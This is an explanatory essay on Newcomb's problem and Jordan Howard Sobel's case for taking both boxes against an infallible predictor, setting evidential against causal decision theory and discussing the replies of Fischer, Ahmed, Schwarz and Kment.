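# Jordan Howard Sobel on Taking Both Boxes against an Infallible Predictor

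## What is Newcomb's problem, and what changes when the predictor never errs?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A predictor forecasts whether you will take one or both of two boxes, and stocks one of them according to its forecast before you choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 paper. People who agree on every fact of the case still disagree about what to do, and their disagreement led philosophers to build a rival to the standard theory of rational choice. Most discussion of the problem assumes a predictor that is very accurate but might err. In *Infallible Predictors* (1988), Jordan Howard Sobel (1929–2010), one of the founders of that rival theory, asked whether it is still rational to take both boxes when the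 predictor does not err.

### The boxes and the money

Nozick gave a compact version of the problem in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a *Scientific American* column that Martin Gardner devoted to Nozick's comments on readers' letters. First, the predictor forecasts your choice. (Nozick suggests a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain.) If it expects you to take only the closed box, it puts $1 million inside. If it expects you to take both boxes or to toss a coin, it leaves the closed box empty. Then you choose. You know all of this and have great confidence in the predictor, but nothing you do now can change what it did.

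| | The closed box holds $1 million | The closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box (one-boxing) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes (two-boxing) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) points out that both boxes in Nozick's original problem were opaque, and that he wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. The usual version differs slightly because later writers made the $1,000 visible and expressed the confidence as a number.

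According to the dominance argument, you should take both boxes because doing so gets you $1,000 more whatever the closed box already holds. The argument compares the two choices within each column of the table. If the million is there, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing brings $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz sharpens the argument by imagining a friend who helped stock the boxes and will signal which choice is better for you. She will signal "both" whether the closed box is full or empty, so you can follow her advice without looking at the signal, or even without having such a friend.

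The other argument favors taking only the closed box, because the predictor is so skilled. It has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you will almost certainly get $1 million if you take only the closed box and $1,000 if you take both. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American*, 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both. Professional philosophers slightly prefer taking both. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

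### Good news and good results

Each line of reasoning has a theory behind it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells you to choose the act that would be the best news. It scores an act A by the value of each possible outcome O, weighted by how probable O is given that you do A:

EV(A) = Σ Cr(O | A) × V(O)

Here Cr is your degree of belief, V is value (for simplicity, dollars), and the sum runs over the outcomes. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works the case in which you are 99% confident that the predictor got it right, whichever way you choose:

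One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT favours one box by a wide margin, and would still favour it if the predictor were barely better than a coin toss. If r is the predictor's reliability, one-boxing is worth r × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxing is worth more whenever r is above 0.5005. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out this cut-off for themselves and saw no remaining puzzle.

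The dominance argument fails in some cases. A student might reason that she will either pass or fail, and that in either case she would rather not have studied. This is a mistake, because studying makes passing more likely. Many readers proposed using dominance only where each state in the columns is equally probable whatever you do. That isn't true in Newcomb's problem, so dominance would not apply.

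Nozick had stated this rule in 1969 and then rejected it. In his counterexample, a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their mid-thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer a scholar's life to a baseball player's. Nozick considers whether he should play baseball because choosing scholarship would be evidence that he has the gene, and calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The choice changes what the son should believe about his father, but it does not change who his father is. On this view, dominance reasoning is ruled out only when the choice influences the state of the world, not when the two are merely correlated. Nozick also cautions that a clear answer in a parallel case does not settle the hard case, since whatever makes one clear and the other hard may also call for different answers.

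Causal decision theory (CDT) builds the point about influence into the calculation. It tells you to choose the act whose expected causal results are best. Robert Stalnaker proposed the formula in 1972, in a letter to the philosopher David Lewis that appeared in print as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*:

U(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ O) × V(O)

The only change is in the weights. "A □→ O" abbreviates "if you did A, O would result", so CDT uses the probability of that conditional where EDT uses the probability of O given A. In Newcomb's problem your choice has no influence on the closed box. Whatever probability p you give to the million's being there, you give the same p to its being there if you took one box and to its being there if you took both. Hence:

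One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more at every value of p, so the result doesn't depend on how accurate the predictor is. Lewis's and Brian Skyrms's versions of CDT give the same answer here, though they include the causal facts in the description of the states instead of using conditionals.

Stalnaker conceded that if you have taken both boxes, you should bet that you will not get the million, and that if you had taken one, you should have bet that you would. He saw no ground for regret in this, because by choosing differently "you could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts". A one-boxer may answer that in this problem the odds are all you have to go on. But EDT has an odd consequence, which Schwarz's textbook sets as an exercise. Suppose the predictor threatens to show you what is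 in the closed box unless you pay £100,000. EDT recommends paying to stay ignorant of a fact that bears directly on your choice. This is because once you had seen the contents, even EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and a predictor who foresaw this would probably have left the closed box empty.

### Two ways to hear "if you had chosen otherwise"

CDT's verdict depends on conditionals such as "if you took both boxes, the million would still be there". People can read such conditionals in two ways, and much of the later dispute is about which reading is right for someone making a choice.

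The standard example is in Lewis (1979), *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, and Lewis took it from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would surely refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after such a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, being generous, would help. The first answer, which is the ordinary reading, keeps yesterday as it was and supposes that Jim asks despite his pride. The second answer changes yesterday to explain why Jim asks. A conditional that says the past would have been different in this way is a backtracking counterfactual.

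Lewis thought counterfactuals were vague and that context settles how to read them, so he allowed backtracking in some contexts. But he took the ordinary, non-backtracking reading as standard and held that we return to it as soon as the special context lapses. Khoo, in *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited*, agrees about the default and cites a supporting experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues. Participants learned that A had caused both B and C, either of which was enough to cause D, and were asked whether D would have happened without B. On the ordinary reading it would, since C still happens. On a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), participants who were asked this first averaged 0.5, while those who had first answered whether A would have happened without B averaged 0. The earlier question had apparently led some of them to reason backwards, and they continued to do so when asked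 about D.

The boxes allow the same two readings as the quarrel. Suppose you take only the closed box and find the million. On the ordinary reading, you would have got $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, because the million was already there. On the backtracking reading, you would have got $1,000, because the predictor would have foreseen your choice and left the closed box empty. CDT uses the ordinary reading. With backtracking conditionals, the same formula recommends taking only the closed box.

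The two-boxer therefore needs a reason to prefer the ordinary reading, and Lewis gives one. He explains causation by chains of ordinary counterfactual dependence, so a theory that evaluates acts by what they would bring about has to use ordinary counterfactuals. That seems a good reason if you already think that choice is about bringing things about, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that facing a nearly perfect predictor is exactly the sort of special context in which backtracking is appropriate.

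### A predictor that never errs

So far the predictor could slip. Suppose now that you are certain it has not. ("Infallible" can mean more than this, but certainty is enough to change the table.)

| | The closed box holds $1 million | The closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 (probability zero) |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 (probability zero) | $1,000 |

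Two of the four outcomes require a mistaken forecast, so you give them zero probability. The other two are a million for taking one box and a thousand for taking both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports that some theorists think the problem then becomes a choice between those two sums, which nobody needs a theory to make. William Lane Craig similarly argues in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) that a properly constructed payoff table vindicates the one-boxer. He is concerned with God's foreknowledge, and takes the result to support those who make the backtracking claim that what God knows depends counterfactually on what people will do. Nozick also favored one box in this limiting case, though he favored both when the forecast was only almost certain to be right.

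One-boxing is more appealing when the predictor never errs, because a two-boxer can no longer hope to be the one in a hundred who gets $1,001,000, as he could when the predictor was 99% accurate. The dominance argument also looks weaker, because each of its two comparisons is now between an outcome you might get and one you are sure you won't. And the argument for one-boxing seems to need only logic. You are certain that you will either take one box and get a million dollars or take both and get a thousand, and a million is better.

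Yet certainty is not a threshold in either formula. For EDT, the advantage of one-boxing rises steadily with the predictor's accuracy, from zero at 50.05% to $979,000 at 99% and $999,000 at 100%. For CDT, the advantage of two-boxing is $1,000 at any accuracy. If certainty makes all the difference, the reason must come from outside both calculations. Arif Ahmed, who has argued for EDT with his own examples, suspects that there is no such reason. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015), he grants that it is attractive to think a certainly correct predictor changes the case, but argues that this thought is irrational and comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion.

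Certainty does expose how CDT arrives at an extra $1,000 for taking both boxes, which was easy to overlook before. The calculation has to include the $1,001,000 outcome, even though you are sure it will not happen. It can include that outcome because CDT weights outcomes by your credence in conditionals about what each act would bring. If you are nearly sure that you will take one box, you are nearly sure that the million is there, and so nearly sure that taking both would bring $1,001,000, even though you give no credence to taking both and getting that sum. These beliefs are consistent, but anyone who takes both boxes against such a predictor has to defend basing a choice on them.

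### Sobel and *Taking Chances*

Sobel had long worked on rational choice before taking up the question. The bibliography at Philosophie.ch lists papers on utilitarianism and repeated prisoner's dilemmas from the 1970s, followed by "Not Every Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb Problem" in 1985. Much of Sobel's later work dealt with attempts to rescue EDT. In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Sobel sorts the replies to Newcomb-like cases, from charges of incoherence, through "stonewalling" (just taking the one box), to arguments that an ideal agent who applied EDT properly would take both. Arguments of this last kind often appeal to what an agent can notice about its own leanings while it deliberates. If you already know which way you lean, your act may give you no new evidence. In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, Sobel (1991) replied that even ideal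 followers of EDT and causal decision theory would choose differently in some Newcomb problems where neither act dominates.

"Infallible Predictors" first appeared in the *Philosophical Review* and became chapter 5 of Sobel's essay collection *Taking Chances* (1994). The chapter is in the second part, "Problems for Evidential Decision Theory", rather than the third, which is devoted to causal decision theory. This placement is surprising because most people would use a predictor that never errs as an objection to causal decision theory, while Sobel counted it as a problem for evidential decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the chapter for the view that Newcomb's problem is still the same kind of problem when the forecast is sure to be right.

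## Why does Sobel take both boxes when the predictor is certain to be right?

A prediction is certain if the person choosing has no doubt that it is right. The predictor might still have been able to make a mistake. Philosophers have used "infallible" to mean that the predictor has a perfect record, that the chooser is certain of the prediction, or that the predictor cannot be wrong. An argument that works for one of these meanings may fail for another.

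### Three kinds of predictor

An inerrant predictor is always right but could have been wrong. For example, a fortune-teller is inerrant if all forty forecasts she makes in her life are correct, even if she would have missed the last one had a letter come a day later. She is inerrant whether or not anyone knows her record is perfect. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, this is all that Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave one of the first full statements of causal decision theory (CDT) in 1978, meant by "infallible".

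*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* defines a certainly correct predictor as one that the chooser is certain is right this time. Suppose a time traveler who has already watched you choose assures you that the forecast was right, without telling you what it was, and you believe her completely. You are then certain that the predictor was right, even though it may only have tossed a coin and been lucky.

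A necessarily correct predictor could not have been wrong. The usual example is God, as in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*. If God cannot hold a false belief, God cannot make a mistaken forecast. The philosopher John Martin Fischer (2001) calls only this kind of predictor "infallible" and calls one that could err but never does "merely inerrant".

A predictor's perfect record makes no difference to your choice unless you know about it, because evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory both work from your degrees of belief. If you think the fortune-teller is 99% reliable, you should use the calculations for a 99% predictor, even if she is in fact never wrong. A two-boxer therefore needs no new argument for a predictor who merely happens to be infallible. But a two-boxer does have to address the case where you are certain she is infallible, because that certainty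 changes the calculations, at least for EDT.

Sobel addressed this question in two works ten years apart. In *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, Weber (2016) describes the first, a 1988 article, as a counterargument to Paul Horwich, who held in 1985 that an act's merit depends only on how likely it is to accompany desirable events. According to Weber, Sobel replied that the predictor's chance of being right may depend on what the agent does, because the agent cannot be sure beforehand that he is unable to falsify the prediction "whatever it is".

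Being sure that you will not prove the predictor wrong is different from being sure that you cannot. Suppose the million is in the closed box and you are about to take only that box. It seems that you could still take the other box too, which would make the forecast wrong. You are certain that you won't, but this belief about what you will do need not limit what you can do.

*Puzzles for the Will*, the later work, is a book of 1998 about free will and determinism. Its second chapter deals with agents who are sure, or nearly sure, that someone has already foreseen whatever they will do. Fischer reports that Sobel defends taking both boxes there, and that he does so for merely inerrant and for necessarily correct predictors alike. (Fischer would take one box from a necessarily correct predictor.)

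Sobel thought that some choices of this sort have no answer. His example is the Samarra problem, named after the tale of a servant who flees Death by riding to Samarra, where Death had planned to meet him. Wherever you decide to go, your decision is evidence that Death will be waiting there, so you wish you had decided otherwise, and no choice survives reflection. The decision to take both boxes does survive reflection, because once you have made it, you believe that the closed box is empty, and $1,000 is still better than nothing.

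### The calculation when you are certain

Sobel had a formula of his own for expected utility. Schwarz (2021), in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, takes it from papers that Sobel published in 1986 and 1989, on either side of "Infallible Predictors":

EU(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ w) × V(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w, which are complete ways for things to go, where Stalnaker's formula summed over outcomes. The conditional is also stricter than Stalnaker's. For Sobel, "A □→ B" is true in just two circumstances. Either B is the case and would remain the case if you did A, or B is not the case but would come about as a causal consequence of your doing A. (Sobel had a more general version for cases where it is a matter of chance what an act would lead to. The boxes do not need it.)

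Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the million is there. Since you are certain that the prediction is right, you must also think there is a 50% chance that you will take one box. Your two possible choices and the presence or absence of the million give four combinations. For each one, you have a credence that it will happen and a credence that it would happen if you made the choice it includes.

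| | Credence that this will happen | Credence that it would happen if you chose that way | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | 0.5 | 0.5 | $1,000,000 |
| One box, nothing there | 0 | 0.5 | $0 |
| Both boxes, million there | 0 | 0.5 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes, nothing there | 0.5 | 0.5 | $1,000 |

EDT conditions on the act. Given that you take one box, the million is certainly there, and given that you take both, it certainly isn't:

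One box: 1 × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000

Two boxes: 1 × $1,000 = $1,000

CDT uses the column of conditionals:

One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

Two boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

The figure that needs defending is the 0.5 for "both boxes, million there", since you are certain that this will not happen. It comes from your 0.5 credence that you will take one box and the million is there. In that case, the million would still be there if you took both boxes (the first part of Sobel's definition), and you would get the extra $1,000 because you took both (the second part).

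Such a pair of beliefs is ordinary. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and a friend who has peeked is about to bet on heads or tails. You haven't seen the coin, but you are certain that she will bet correctly. Your credence that she will bet on tails and lose is zero. Yet your credence that she *would* lose if she bet on tails is one half, because you think the coin is equally likely to be showing heads or tails, and a bet on tails would not turn it over. An outcome can have probability zero just because nobody will do the thing that would lead to it.

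The example shows that the beliefs are consistent, but not that a chooser should act on them. A one-boxer can fairly point out that you are watching in this example, while she is betting.

On the causal view, a dominance argument needs a table whose columns are beyond your influence. One-boxers might try to make their own dominance argument by replacing the columns "million" and "nothing" with "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", an alternative Nozick noted in 1969. If the predictor is certain to be right, the second column drops out, and in the first column one box pays $1,000,000 and two pay $1,000. But on the causal view your choice influences whether the predictor is right, even though it can't influence what is in the box. With the million already in place, taking one box makes the predictor right and taking both would make it wrong. Weber's summary of Sobel's reply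 to Horwich seems to rest on the same point.

In Weber's own model, perfect prediction does not settle the choice. The predictor is a player who loses whenever its forecast is wrong, and the agent assigns some probability p to the predictor being able to see the choice and then restock the closed box. An agent who cares only about expected money takes one box if p is at least $1,000 ÷ $1,000,000, or 0.001, and otherwise takes both. In equilibrium the forecast is always right, whether p is above or below that threshold. So an agent who thinks it very unlikely that the predictor can act after the choice will take both boxes, even though the predictor makes no mistakes. The model illustrates the case for taking both boxes more than it independently supports it, because the usual way of solving such games already holds the other player's earlier move fixed while the agent compares options, and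 one-boxers question that assumption.

### Do the weights add up?

Schwarz objects to Sobel's formula on a different ground. An expected value is a weighted average, so its weights should sum to one, but the causal clause may prevent this. A world that you could have brought about but won't may not be wholly a causal consequence of the act, since much of it happened before you were born. If it isn't, "A □→ w" is true only where you actually do A and w is the actual world. The formula then adds up the values of the worlds in which you do the act, each weighted by its probability, without correcting for how likely you are to do the act.

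Schwarz calls the result crazy. Every act you are certain not to choose gets a value of zero. If you may take either 50 cents or a dollar, and you are 90% confident you will take the 50 cents, then the 50 cents scores 0.45 and the dollar scores 0.10. If you think you are equally likely to take one box or both, the weights on each act would sum to only one half. The formula would then give $500,000 for one box and $500 for both, so Sobel's own formula would recommend one-boxing.

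Sobel cannot have meant this, as Schwarz says. But if the clause excludes even a few of the worlds that an act would lead to, the weights still add up to less than one, and the act's value shifts toward zero. If the clause excludes none, it has no effect, and Sobel's theory is the same as Stalnaker's and as Gibbard and Harper's. Schwarz suspects that Sobel added the clause only to indicate which reading of an ordinary "if" he had in mind, not as an extra restriction.

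A case that Schwarz borrows from Cian Dorr gives some support to such a clause. A man called Frank has spent his life defending a true theory of the laws of nature, in a world where those laws fix everything that happens. Frank is not going to give $1,000 to charity. On Lewis's reading of counterfactuals, if he had given it, the past would have been the same and the laws slightly different, so his life's work would have been a mistake. A formula that uses ordinary counterfactuals counts this against the gift, which is absurd. A Sobel-style formula that sums over outcomes leaves this out, because the gift would not have *caused* the laws to differ. Schwarz also gives related cases in which the clause does not help.

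This has little effect on Sobel's verdict about the boxes. If you drop the clause and keep the ordinary, non-backtracking conditional, the weights for each act are 0.5 and 0.5, and the totals are again $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both. The verdict therefore depends on the non-backtracking reading but not on Sobel's wording.

### Which conditionals should a chooser use?

A one-boxer can accept CDT's formula but dispute how to read its conditionals. Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, argued for a backtracking reading. This reading has some appeal when you have to choose, because it assigns a million to taking one box and a thousand to taking both, which are the outcomes you expect people to get. If the predictor is certain to be right, you give no credence to any others. On the ordinary reading, one of the two conditionals always gives an outcome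 that you are certain will not happen.

Backtracking conditionals are also good English. *Two-boxing is irrational* describes a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep. He rose at eight today, and we can truly say that if he had risen at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. But nobody would advise him to get up early tomorrow in order to have gone to bed early tonight. Lewis's standard reading does better here because it separates what an act would bring about from what it would be a sign of.

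Lewis could accept the one-boxer's expectations. In a 1981 passage that *Two-boxing is irrational* quotes, he says that indicative conditionals ("if I take one box I will be a millionaire") convince one-boxers and that counterfactuals convince two-boxers. Both sets of conditionals can be true. Horgan's proposal is more ambitious because it gives the one-boxer counterfactuals as well, so the question becomes which reading of the counterfactuals ought to guide choice. Horgan thinks it should be the one that tracks what will happen, while Lewis thinks it should be the one that tracks what the act brings about. It is hard to see what neutral consideration would decide between them, and Horgan titled a 1985 paper "Newcomb's problem: A stalemate".

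*Two-boxing is irrational* tries to get past the stalemate by granting two-boxers their reading and asking what they are aiming at. They expect $1,000, which is less than they expect from one box, so their aim can only be to get more than they *would* get by taking one box. The paper allows that such an aim can justify an act, but only if it leads to another aim that can be stated without a "would". For example, a businessman who wants to make more than his rival would have made, and who thinks the rival would have made $1 million, therefore aims to make more than $1 million. That aim rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. Someone who has decided to take both boxes believes that the closed box is empty, and so that taking one box would bring nothing. His corresponding aim is to get more than nothing. That aim gives him no reason to prefer two boxes, since he must also admit that if he takes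 one box he will get $1 million.

A two-boxer will probably reject the principle, and the paper acknowledges that this is the way to avoid its conclusion. Comparing options means asking what each would bring, and it is not obvious why the answer must be restated in other terms before it can count. The argument does show that a two-boxer facing a certainly correct predictor knows he will get only $1,000. The usual defense is that two-boxers who got $1,000 never had the opportunity to get more, since their closed boxes were empty. In a later paper, Ahmed argues that this defense is unavailable to people who hold that an agent has no opportunity to do otherwise in a Frankfurt case, where someone acts on his own but a standby device would have forced the same act if he had wavered.

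The same dispute arises over the time traveler's assurance. Nikk Effingham and Huw Price hold that in some Newcomb problems with time travel and foreknowledge, information about the future makes the evidential choice rational. Bourne and Caddick Bourne grant that such cases have some intuitive appeal, but find neither position compelling.

### From nearly certain to certain

In his 1969 paper, Nozick considered a chooser who knows that the prediction is correct, and found it natural to argue for taking one box. But he doubted that certainty should make such a difference. He asked whether a two-boxer like himself really wanted to recommend one box when the prediction is known to be correct, but both when the predictor's method fails once in twenty billion cases.

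Nozick contrasts near-certainty with certainty and doesn't address whether the predictor could have erred. Fischer had once credited him with suggesting that a predictor who never errs calls for a different choice than one who cannot err. In *Puzzles for the Will*, Sobel pointed out that Nozick never discussed how the two are related. Fischer accepted the correction and said it showed he had underestimated his own originality.

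Nozick's question contains an argument that Teddy Seidenfeld pressed in 1984, in comments on causal decision theory, and that Ahmed took up in 2015. If the predictor's error rate shrinks step by step, no step is large enough to reverse a sensible choice, and the last step, from almost zero to zero, is the smallest. The calculations support this. With one error in twenty billion, EDT puts one-boxing ahead by $999,000 less a hundredth of a cent, and removing the last possibility of error restores that hundredth of a cent. Under CDT, removing it changes nothing, and two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead.

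A small change in accuracy can alter a choice where the options are tied, as they are for EDT at 50.05%, but neither theory has a tie near certainty. Someone who takes both boxes at 99.9999% and one box at 100% therefore jumps from preferring two boxes by $1,000 to preferring one by $999,000. Certainty removes two of the four outcomes instead of making them rare, but neither theory's recommendation changes, because EDT already gave those outcomes almost no weight and CDT never weighted them by how likely they were to occur.

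This rules out taking both boxes against a fallible predictor but only one against an infallible predictor. It leaves open whether to take one box in both cases or both boxes in both cases. A one-boxer can start from the certain case, where taking a million over a thousand looks obvious, and argue that the same choice is right when the predictor errs once in a hundred. Sobel's side can start from the fallible predictor, where the contents of the box are plainly settled, and observe that they are no less settled when the predictor improves. Each argument depends on its starting point. Ahmed defends EDT and Sobel opposed it, yet they agree that certainty should not change the choice.

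Ahmed explains psychologically why infallibility seems to matter, and the works that *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* cites suggest which illusion he has in mind. They include Maurice Allais's 1953 paper on choice under risk and a 1981 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on how framing affects decisions. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 78% of participants preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. When the choice was between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, only 42% preferred the chance of $30. The second pair is the first with each probability divided by four, so anyone who maximizes expected utility should choose the same way in both. People apparently give an outcome extra weight when it is guaranteed.

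The same habit would make a guaranteed million more attractive, so Ahmed's diagnosis is plausible for people who switch to one box only at certainty. The experiment isn't an exact match, though, because it offered one sure option and one gamble, while a predictor who is certain to be right makes the result of both choices sure. The diagnosis also doesn't apply to anyone who would already take one box if the predictor were 99% likely to be right.

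## What should you do if the predictor could not have been wrong?

Even if you are certain that a forecast is right, you can still think that you could take either one box or both. But if the predictor could not have been wrong, and it made its forecast yesterday, only one of the two acts still seems possible for you. Sobel and John Martin Fischer disagreed about what a chooser should conclude from this. The same difficulty arises without a predictor if the past and the laws of nature together determine everything you do.

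### Extending the actual past

In *The Metaphysics of Free Will* (1994), Fischer wanted an argument for two-boxing that would not depend on whether backtracking conditionals are true. He began with the principle that you can only do what extends the actual past, and inferred that only the possible continuations of that past bear on your reasons. If an inerrant predictor has put the million in the closed box, every world you can now bring about has that million in its past, and you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. If the predictor left the box empty, that is also part of the past in every world you can bring about, and you again get $1,000 more by taking both.

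Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, denied that a two-boxer can grant the backtracking conditionals and keep the dominance argument in this way. The combination is difficult to defend, because anyone who accepts that the box would have been empty if you had taken both will be reluctant to agree that you can take both and find the million.

Fischer's argument for taking both boxes no longer applies if the predictor is necessarily correct. If the million is there, the only world that extends the past is one in which you take one box. If the box is empty, the only such world is one in which you take both. Either way, you can do only one thing, which is trivially the best you can do, so neither act dominates. You don't know which situation you are in, but you know that you are much better off in the world where you take one box. Since there is no dominance argument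 for taking both, Fischer concludes that taking one box is rational.

A two-boxer could accept every step of Fischer's argument except the last, which compares the two worlds by how well off you are in each. EDT would compare the acts in the same way, and Fischer does not show that we should follow EDT whenever dominance reasoning does not apply.

### The sealed door

In *Puzzles for the Will*, Sobel called Fischer's conclusion "doubly strange". First, it concerns what it is rational to choose when the chooser has no choice. Suppose there is a prize behind each of two doors, and you are sure that exactly one door is sealed shut. Sobel held that you cannot deliberate about which door to leave by. You can only wonder which one you will leave by and hope it leads to the better prize. Second, Fischer's principle implies that whatever you do is rational by default, because you could not have done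 anything else. Two-boxing would then be as rational, for anyone who does it, as one-boxing.

Fischer replied in 2001 that having a choice requires alternatives, but making one does not. Perhaps you can't deliberate about which door to leave by, but you can weigh the reasons for choosing each door and decide which reasons are better. Fischer admits that this departs from common sense. He answers the second objection by saying that he is asking what is rational given what you know, and you don't know that taking one box is impossible for you.

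The answer to the second objection seems right. Kment gives an example in which someone rolls a die and puts $1,000 in box X if it lands on one, and in box Y otherwise. Unknown to you, it lands on one. In one sense you ought to take X, since the money is there. In a second sense, which depends on what you know, you ought to take Y. Whatever you do against a necessarily correct predictor is the best you could have done in the first sense. But this doesn't settle what you ought to do in the second sense, which is the one decision theory studies.

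The answer to the first objection works better for doors than for boxes. You can choose the sealed door, push, and find that it won't open. But the predictor has forecast the choice itself, so you cannot even choose the impossible option. You can still compare the two options without knowing which is possible, but Sobel could say that this is only a way of working out what to hope for.

Sobel does not recommend taking both boxes against every infallible predictor, although Fischer's statement that he "disagrees with the One-Box approach in the context of infallibility" makes it sound as though he does. The sealed door shows that he would not recommend either act. He recommends taking both boxes when the predictor is inerrant, and when you are certain that it is right, provided you think that you could take one box or both. If you are sure that only one act is open to you, he thinks you have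 no decision to make.

Sobel did not think that God's foreknowledge must leave you only one possible act. He suggested that God might apprehend the future directly, without any earlier mental state that represents it, so that God's knowledge of your act need not be a fixed part of the past. Fischer objects that this would require backward causation on a large scale and would make it mysterious how God could act on such knowledge. The objection is stronger in the case of the boxes, because God must already have put in the million or left it out, and whether the money is there is an ordinary fact about the past, whatever God's mind is like.

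Hubin and Ross (1985) had discussed infallible predictors in *Newcomb's perfect predictor*, published in *Noûs* three years before Sobel's article, and both Sobel and Ahmed later cited the paper. A predictor might also make sure of being right by interfering with your decision. Talbott (1987) argues, according to the abstract on PhilArchive, that such a case is not a standard Newcomb problem and that properly qualified versions of the two decision theories agree about it.

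### Betting on what the past has settled

Determinism is the view that the state of the world at any past time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. If it is true, yesterday's state and the laws amount to a forecast of your act that could not be wrong. Ahmed devised a bet on that forecast. *Causal Decision Theory is false* presents the bet as an offer from Billy to Suzie, a determinist.

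Suppose you are the determinist, and you can raise your arm or leave it down. Either act places a bet on P, the claim that the state of the world yesterday and the actual laws of nature determine that you will leave it down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Leave it down | $1 | −$10 |

You are certain that P is true if you leave your arm down and false if you raise it. So you are certain that raising it will lose $1 and that leaving it down will win $1. But P is about the past and the laws, and you cannot influence either. CDT therefore gives P the same probability p whichever act it is assessing:

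Raise your arm: p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1 = 11p − 1

Leave it down: p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10 = 11p − 10

Raising your arm does $9 better than the alternative at every value of p, so CDT recommends a bet that you are sure to lose. *Causal Decision Theory is false* takes this to refute the theory.

The $10 prize counts in favor of raising your arm because of Lewis's reading of conditionals. Suppose P is true and you leave your arm down. On this reading, if you had raised it, yesterday would have been no different, and a tiny breach of the actual laws of nature (a "small miracle") would have caused your arm to rise. So P would still have been true, and you would have won $10.

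The two-boxer reasons the same way about the $1,001,000, and a one-boxer can say that the bet only makes the mistake easier to see. But to collect $1,001,000 from an inerrant predictor, you would only have to prove it wrong, while to collect the $10 you would have to break a law of nature. Anyone who wants to decline Ahmed's bet and still take both boxes has to show that this difference matters.

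Changing the conditionals in CDT is not enough. McNamara (2024) explains in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* that the standard theory implies that if anything were different now, either something would violate the laws or the distant past would be different. Cian Dorr prefers to keep the laws and let the past vary. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* points out that a version of CDT built on Dorr's conditionals gives the verdicts Ahmed wants. But Kment rewords the bet so that P is about yesterday's actual state and whatever the laws may be, and this version then picks the losing side.

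### Which outcomes can you ignore?

Kment's own theory starts from the idea that you should hold fixed every fact that your decision does not affect. He adds that you should assess each act on the assumption that those facts leave it open. If you are certain that the facts fix what you do, then "this act is open" amounts to "I will do this", and assessing an act on that assumption is the same as using EDT. If you are certain that they don't fix it, every act is open and the assumption tells you nothing, so you use CDT. In between, you take a weighted average:

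Value of A = Cr(fixed | A is open) × (EDT's value for A if your act is fixed) + Cr(not fixed | A is open) × (CDT's value for A if it is not)

In Ahmed's bet, this gives −$1 for raising your arm and $1 for leaving it down. In Newcomb's problem, the answer then depends on what you believe about your own act. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable, and you are equally likely to take one box or both.

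| Your credence that facts beyond your influence fix your act | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5 | $663,333 | $337,667 |
| 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

On these numbers, taking one box becomes the better choice once the credence passes about 0.2%. Taking both is therefore better only for people who are almost sure that nothing beyond their influence fixes what they do. But if you are sure that the facts leave both acts open, Kment tells you to take both boxes, even if you are also certain that the predictor is right.

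Suppose you are sure that the facts give one of the two acts a 99% chance, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. The theory values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000 in each case. But when you become sure that the facts settle the act outright, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000. One could make the same complaint here that Ahmed made about certainty in the predictor. Kment replies that the jump follows from two reasonable assumptions. The value of an act depends on how likely you think it is that the million is there, and you should assess each act on the assumption that it is open. As long as both acts have some chance, learning that one-boxing is open gives you no evidence about the closed box. Once the facts settle the act, you can infer from one-boxing being open that you will one-box, and your credence in the million rises from 50% to 99%.

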